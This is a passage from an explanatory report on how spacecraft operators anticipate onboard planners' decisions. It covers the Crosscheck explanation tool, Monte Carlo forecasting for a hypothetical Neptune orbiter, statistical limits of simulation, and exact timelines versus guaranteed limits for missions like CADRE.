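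Chan and colleagues also found that intentions take shape gradually, over many discussions. Hazelrig and colleagues say that users already know what they want and the challenge is getting them to be upfront about it. Both can be true of the same scientist, who may know from the start that an image needs good light but decide how much delay is acceptable only after hearing what else has to fit into the sol. The constraint in the plan file records the result of that discussion but not the reasons. If conditions on Mars then change, the planner has no information about which part of the compromise mattered most.

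The study is small and predates the Onboard Planner's control of the rover by about two years. Chan and colleagues set out to examine trust in autonomous systems, but their three groups describe how people work with each other. The interviews are good evidence that operators find their intentions hard to express, but they cannot show how well those operators would have predicted the planner's decisions.

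### How Crosscheck explains a missing activity

When the ground scheduler, Copilot, leaves out an activity, operators need to know which constraint to change. The companion tool, Crosscheck, shows the schedule after each step, along with the activities still to come and those that did not fit. It also looks for the first step at which the missing activity could no longer be scheduled.

It finds this step by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. For example, if an observation ranks 16th in priority and does not fit, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with that observation and only some of the 15 activities ranked above it.

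| Higher-ranked activities included | Does the observation fit? |
|---|---|
| first 7 | yes |
| first 11 | no |
| first 9 | yes |
| first 10 | yes |

Four runs are enough to show that the observation stopped fitting when the scheduler placed the 11th activity, a drive in this example. The search works because the scheduler never moves an activity after placing it, so each added activity normally leaves less room for the observation.

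Some activities depend on earlier ones. If the observation requires the drill to be stowed, a trial without the stowing activity would fail for the wrong reason. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the trial includes every higher-ranked activity that could meet it.

Next, Crosscheck works out which constraints conflict. In this example, the observation must start between 10:00 and 11:00. It must also follow the drive, which ends at 11:30, and it needs the mast, which is available from 9:00 to 12:00. Each constraint alone leaves some possible start times. Crosscheck compares them in pairs and finds that no start time fits both the allowed window and the drive. The operator can extend the window past 11:30 or make the drive finish earlier. If every pair had left some possible start times, Crosscheck would have tried groups of three, and so on. The number of combinations could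 become very large, but Agrawal and colleagues report that in realistic plans the largest conflicting set had three constraints.

An energy shortage is harder to explain because it may have no single cause. The battery may be too low at 10:00 because of everything the rover has done since midnight. Crosscheck lists the earlier activities by how much energy each used, so that operators can look for one to move. In the 2020 version, this list could mislead operators by including activities that had no effect on the shortage. If the battery had filled completely at 6:00, nothing before then could have caused a shortage at 10:00, but the list still included activities from before 6:00. Agrawal and colleagues planned to correct this.

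An operator may also need to run Crosscheck more than once, because it reports the first step at which the activity fails, and correcting that problem may reveal another later in the priority order.

### What the developers tested

During development, Agrawal and colleagues held weekly sessions in which science planners built plans, ran Copilot and used Crosscheck to find out why activities were missing. Feedback was positive, and the planners could usually tell what to change just by reading the notes attached to the missing activity. But terms such as "valid intervals" were unfamiliar to people without a background in scheduling, and to understand the whole display they had to know that Copilot places activities in priority order. The developers concluded that new users would need in-depth training.

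This is useful evidence that Crosscheck helps people repair a plan. It would be stronger if some planners had worked on the same problems without the tool, or if the paper reported how many people used it and how long they took.

A related tool shows many possible versions of a sol instead of explaining one schedule. It displays how often each activity failed across the simulated runs, how often activities overlapped, and whether they changed order. *Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization* (Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a preliminary test the tool seemed to make operators more confident in the onboard scheduler and more likely to adopt it. Confidence helps a mission introduce new software, but the pilots in the simulator were more confident than their knowledge justified. Asking operators to predict a schedule and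 comparing their answers with the planner's would measure their understanding better than their confidence does.

### Is a simpler planner easier to anticipate?

Perseverance's team often gave up some performance to keep the system simple, for example by leaving features switched off, so operators have fewer behaviors to learn.

A simple planner also limits how far a change can spread. If an optional observation is ranked below two required arm activities, a planner that searched for the lowest total heating might move both arm activities to make room for it. The Onboard Planner places the arm activities first, so adding the observation cannot move them within a single planning run. An operator can add it without working out the whole schedule again.

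But a short procedure can produce results that are hard to predict, as when a four-minute delay removes an activity. Operators were also surprised about heating, despite the procedure's simplicity. Experienced operators were used to human planners who tried to save energy, so a planner that minimized heating might have matched their expectations better, even though its calculations would have been more complicated. How easily people can predict what software will do depends partly on what they already expect from it.

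The case for explanations is that they would let a mission use a more capable planner while operators still understand its decisions. Agrawal and colleagues argue that Crosscheck helps users build a mental model of the scheduler as well as fix individual plans. Someone who sees every week that higher-ranked activities take the best times will eventually predict it without being told.

However, Crosscheck benefits from the planner's simplicity. If the scheduler could revise earlier choices, there might be no single step at which an activity stopped fitting, and the explanation would have to compare whole schedules. Reading explanations also takes time out of a shift of about six hours, and people may not be able to use what they read. Sarter and Woods found that some pilots could recite facts about the flight management system but could not apply them in flight.

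Airlines have also kept their systems simpler by leaving features unused. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that their pilots did not use certain features, or that a company policy dealt with a known problem. Woods and Sarter see this as making up for weaknesses in the design. On Perseverance, the people preparing the planner for operations also decided which features to leave out, so operators never had to learn those features and then learn to avoid them.

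The ground tool that narrows start windows to save heating energy keeps the rover's planner simple. It does the more complicated calculation before uplink, when operators can see the result and change it. But the tool relies on predicted temperatures. If the morning is warmer than predicted, the rover may wait for a window to open when it could have started earlier with little extra heating.

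## What can be forecast when there are too many possible outcomes to replay?

Perseverance's team can plan from one likely run of a sol because it knows the rover's surroundings fairly well and the rover can wait if something goes wrong. A team flying a probe past Neptune's moon Triton would have neither advantage. It couldn't tell beforehand whether any of Triton's plumes would be active, and the probe couldn't stop and wait for help with a fault, because radio signals take about four hours to reach it and the flyby is soon over.

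JPL set up a project for fiscal years 2020 to 2023 to work out how people could operate such a probe. The project built on Perseverance's ground tools. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, describes the test case, an imaginary orbiter that tours the Neptune system and passes Triton several times, carrying two cameras, a spectrometer and a plasma instrument.

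### Goals instead of a timeline

Scientists would send this orbiter goals rather than timed commands. *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Chien and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of collecting more than 15 hours of magnetic measurements, plus five observations at specified sun angles if the orbiter detects plumes. The onboard planner works out when to sleep, wake up and warm the instruments. *Operations for Autonomy* (Verma, Ingham and colleagues, 2022) gives a matching example in which the image storage fills up, so the planner skips further plume observations and collects more magnetic data.

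The planner needs rules for such choices in advance. On today's missions, teams usually work out how goals relate in discussion and don't record it explicitly. For the orbiter, they would give each goal a priority, limits on time and resources, and a measure of progress. If a campaign needs ten plumes, for instance, each one counts as 10 percent progress. Scientists could also ask for more than the orbiter can do. They would rank all the goals and accept that the lowest-ranked ones will probably not happen, rather than cut the plan until it fits.

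### Thousands of simulated flybys

To forecast what the probe will do with these goals, the team first describes what might vary. The length of an activity may follow a bell curve, a camera may have a small chance of resetting, and a plume may or may not be active. The forecasting software draws a value for each, simulates the flyby with a copy of the onboard planner, and records which goals the probe met and how much energy and storage it used. It then repeats the process with new values, a method called Monte Carlo forecasting. The project used MEXEC, the planner that had flown on ASTERIA, and ran the simulations in parallel on cloud computers because each one covers many hours of flight.

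The software groups runs with similar outcomes and sorts the groups by likelihood. Here is an invented result for three observations that compete for time.

| Observations completed | Runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| A and B | 4,800 |
| A and C | 3,000 |
| B and C | 1,500 |
| only A | 500 |
| A, B and C | 200 |

The probe completes observation A in 85 percent of the runs, B in 65 percent and C in 47 percent. A team that saw only these figures would be far too optimistic about completing all three. If the observations were independent, the probe would complete all three in 26 percent of the runs, but it does so in only 2 percent, because time spent on one is not available for the others.

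The display overlays the battery and storage levels from all the runs, so the team can look at the lowest charge in the worst runs instead of relying on an average.

When someone adds a goal, arrows on the display show which outcomes have become more or less likely. The design also includes suggested changes to the plan, such as adding or relaxing a constraint, but Castano and colleagues postponed developing the software that would generate them.

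### What a set of clean runs proves

Suppose a plan has an unknown chance p of draining the battery too far, and the team runs n independent simulations without seeing it happen. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, the team sets this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | Failure rate is below about |
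|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

So 300 clean runs support, at most, a claim that the risk is under 1 percent. That may be enough for an optional picture, but not for a fault that could end the mission, because a 1 percent risk on each of 50 flybys means about a 40 percent chance that at least one goes wrong.

The limit also applies only if the simulator draws conditions as often as they occur in reality. A simulator with Remote Agent's mistaken assumption that turns take at most 20 minutes could run ten million times without showing a failure that only a longer turn would cause. The problem is worse for Triton, because nobody has good figures for how often its plumes are active. Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*, acknowledge that a team can't anticipate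 every situation, though it can model the uncertainties it knows about. After a few thousand runs, a Triton team would probably learn more by repeating them with a different assumed plume rate than by adding runs at the same rate.

Rare events need a different approach. If the camera resets on one flyby in 100, then 300 ordinary runs include only about three resets. The team can force a reset in half the runs and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the probe loses its main observation in 15 of the 150 runs with a reset and in 3 of the 150 without one, which is 10 percent and 2 percent. The overall risk is then

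0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.1%

The team now has a usable estimate for flybys with a reset, which it could not get from three runs. Vaquero, Chien and colleagues (2023) report in *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* that the project's final software learns from earlier runs to choose its samples more efficiently.

### How operators used the forecasts

The project's first user study lasted three days and had six participants. Four came from JPL flight projects, and the other two were members of the research team who already knew the scenario. The participants used mock-ups, which a facilitator operated, to plan a flyby, review the simulations and analyze the data that came back.

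The previous flyby had revealed an unexpected plume. The participants wanted to see it again, but it might have died down, so they told the probe to image the plume only if the onboard software still detected it. In the simulated flyby, the plume was active and the probe imaged it. Then the researchers made the camera reset, which left time for only the less important of the older targets. They wanted to see whether operators would still trust the software after that result.

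Participants generally completed their tasks, but they had only a rough preview of the forecasts while they were negotiating over goals. They saw the detailed results from 10,000 simulations later. Those results included a 2 percent chance of observing all the plumes of interest, which the participants had assumed was impossible. One scientist said that learning this so late could mean "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing".

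The complaint is only partly fair. In the other 98 percent of cases the probe still has to drop something, so the scientists needed to agree on a ranking anyway. But the 2 percent chance is a good reason to keep the third observation in the plan at low priority instead of deleting it. An earlier preview could also use 150 runs instead of 10,000, since 150 runs have a 95 percent chance of showing a 2 percent outcome at least once.

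Forecasts also changed what scientists argued about. On a sequenced mission they argue over what goes into the plan, but here they argued over the ranking, because nobody would know where the cutoff fell until the probe flew. One scientist saw the chance of an observation drop from almost 100 percent to 70 after a colleague added a new one, and felt that this undermined the original plan. The group then discussed ways to reach a compromise or to relax the plan without using autonomy. A forecast can show that a change helps the mission as a whole, but not whether one team should bear the risk. Some participants also found it arbitrary to base such decisions on models of places that humans know little about.

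In a second study, eight JPL scientists and operators worked through two simulated flybys and two full sessions of data analysis. Verma, Ingham and colleagues made this study harder than the first by including competing goals, unintuitive schedules and several faults to investigate. They report that the tools supported the work and helped users trust the software. As with the airline pilots, showing that users trust the software is a weaker result than showing that they can correctly predict what it will do.

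### An engineer who knows both the plan and the planner

The project's main staffing recommendation, given in *Operations for Autonomy* (Rossi, Verma and colleagues, 2023), is to include an autonomy engineer in both uplink and downlink. This engineer understands both ordinary operations and the onboard software. Before the flyby, the engineer merges the teams' goals into one plan. Afterwards, the engineer uses the same knowledge to help the downlink team judge whether an odd schedule reflects what the scientists asked for or points to a fault.

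The proposal is sensible, because someone who sees only the telemetry can't tell whether skipping a target was a mistake. Perseverance's OBP Chair did similar work, but only temporarily. Operators of a probe that visits Triton once every few months would get much less practice, so they might need the role permanently. The evidence from the first study is weak, though, because the autonomy engineer was one of the two participants from the research team.

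The final recommendations also include training people on the software early and letting them send both goals and ordinary sequences. Remote Agent's operators had asked for the same mix in the 1990s.

### Working out what happened

Perseverance's operators can rerun the scheduler from recorded inputs. A Neptune probe might not have enough downlink capacity to send the inputs for every planning run, and it certainly couldn't send every picture in which its software looked for a plume.

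Castano and colleagues propose filling the gaps with estimates. Suppose the probe reports no plumes in five pictures. Either there were none to see, or someone set the detector's threshold wrongly. Say there is a 5 percent chance beforehand of a wrong setting, in which case the detector never finds anything. A working detector should find a plume in 45 percent of pictures. It would then miss five times in a row with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent. The chance that the setting is wrong becomes

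0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 51%

After one empty picture, it would have been 9 percent. The downlink team now has a reason to check the threshold before the next flyby, even though it has not seen any of the pictures. The result depends on the assumed 45 percent and on the pictures being independent. They may not be independent if they all show the same quiet region.

Operators also compare telemetry with simulations run before the flyby, but most of those no longer apply. If the probe found a plume, runs without one are useless for judging the battery. Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues therefore let operators filter the runs by the events and decisions that occurred. Rossi and colleagues say "nominal" then comes to mean "in family", which means similar to the matching runs.

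The filter can leave few runs. If plumes appear in 30 percent of 10,000 simulations and the camera resets in 1 percent, only about 30 runs have both. Operators also must not filter by the quantity they are checking. If a heater is stuck on and drains the battery, keeping only the runs with a low battery will make the fault look normal.

All this requires many models, and someone has to keep them consistent. Rossi and colleagues found that people are reluctant to adopt a tool if they must first build new models for it. Their later software reuses the onboard planner's models to estimate resources. That saves work, but where telemetry is sparse, an error in the planner's model will carry over into the reconstruction. Castano and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the designs were fairly mature but that the tools still needed investment before missions could use them.

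### Three kinds of forecast

A team that can't have an exact timeline can still have probabilities, or limits that the spacecraft will not cross.

| Forecast | Example | What operators need it for | What makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact timeline | the probe turns toward Earth at 14:02 | timing commands from the ground, booking antennas, having the right specialists on shift | any event that changes the schedule |
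| Probability distribution | a 70 percent chance of imaging the plume | ranking goals, reserving downlink, deciding whether to change the plan | wrong assumptions about how often things happen |
| Guaranteed limit | the battery stays above 40 percent | protecting the spacecraft, planning the next period without knowing the details of this one | a fault, or an error in the measurement or model behind the limit |

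Simulations give only a probability, however many the team runs. A guarantee requires a worst-case calculation or an onboard check. If 50 of 10,000 runs end with too little charge, the team can have the software cancel optional observations when the battery approaches its limit. Those flybys then lose an observation instead of endangering the probe. If the charge estimate can be off by 3 percentage points, the software has to cancel observations at an estimated 43 percent to keep the actual charge above 40 percent.

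Limits are little help in predicting how much science a probe will do, since a probe that stayed idle for the whole flyby would stay within all of them. Operators therefore also need the probabilities to judge whether the limits leave the probe enough freedom to meet its goals.

### A lander, three rovers and a satellite network

The Europa Lander is a concept for a mission to one of Jupiter's icy moons. NASA has not approved it, so JPL has run its planning prototypes for the lander only on Earth. The prototypes used MEXEC, and Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues say the simulations focused largely on cases where nothing fails. The Neptune project added faults and a wider range of environments.

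For a lander with a fixed supply of energy, the most useful limit would protect the energy it needs to send its results to Earth. Suppose sending them takes 300 watt-hours and digging a sample takes between 50 and 200. A rule that assumes every dig will take 200 allows digging only when at least 500 watt-hours remain. Operators then know that the lander will have enough energy to send its results, but not how many samples it will collect. The rule also sometimes forbids a dig that would have been safe, such as one that would have used only 100 watt-hours when 480 remained.

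CADRE, NASA's group of three small Moon rovers, is closer to flight. The rovers will spend about two weeks mapping a patch of ground, according to *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026). They will elect a leader, divide up the work and replan as a group when one of them runs low on charge. Rossi and colleagues listed the mission for 2024. As of September 2026, it was due to launch late that year on IM-3, a flight by Intuitive Machines. IM-3 had not launched by mid-November, when the company's chief executive said the company remained "laser focused" on the mission, as reported in Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026).

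The three rovers can behave in too many ways to list. If each one either keeps working or stops to recharge in any given hour, there are eight combinations an hour and over a billion in ten hours. But the maximum for some totals is easy to calculate. If no rover can drive more than 100 meters a day, the group covers at most 300, whichever rover leads. CADRE's planners have adopted the Neptune project's tool for writing and inspecting goals. Vaquero, Chien and colleagues report that it greatly improved modeling time and that people without a background in planning could use it. This is evidence that the tool helps people state goals, but there is no evidence yet from CADRE of how well they can forecast the result.

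FAME (Federated Autonomous Measurement) is a planned three-year test of dynamic targeting with up to 50 assets that alert one another. JPL said in 2025 that the test would begin later that year, which would put it in its early stages in late 2026. Forecasting the whole network would require knowing what every satellite will see. Forecasting for one satellite is easier if its software may accept only a set number of outside requests. If the cap were two per orbit, each operator would reserve energy and storage for two extra images, even if a large storm triggered all 50 satellites at once.

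### Exact predictions or limits?

The case for exact predictability is strongest when an activity has to fit with something outside the spacecraft, or when there is only one chance to do it. For example, an engine burn must happen at the right point in the orbit, and a ground antenna also serves other missions. Engineers can also test a fixed sequence exactly as it will run, and a departure from that sequence is a clearer sign of trouble than a departure from a forecast of what an onboard planner will do.

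However, a fixed sequence makes only the commands predictable. If a plume appears after the team has written the sequence, the operators know the probe will miss it. If the camera resets, the sequence may continue with pictures that no longer matter while the probe passes the best target. The timeline is accurate only as long as nothing unexpected happens, and much of the reason for going to Triton is to observe things the team did not expect.

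Limits are more reliable in unknown surroundings because they don't depend on guessing which events will occur. They are also easier for other teams to use. A power engineer can plan the week after a flyby from a minimum battery charge, without studying 10,000 schedules. But a limit wide enough to be safe may be too loose to help. A scientist can't decide whether to ask for another flyby knowing only that the probe will return between 0 and 500 images.

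Teams can combine approaches within a single flight. The Neptune designs allow priorities and fixed constraints in the same plan, so operators could fix the times of the engine burn and the most important picture, and cap the energy and storage for everything else. They would then need simulations only for the optional observations, where a wrong forecast does the least harm.
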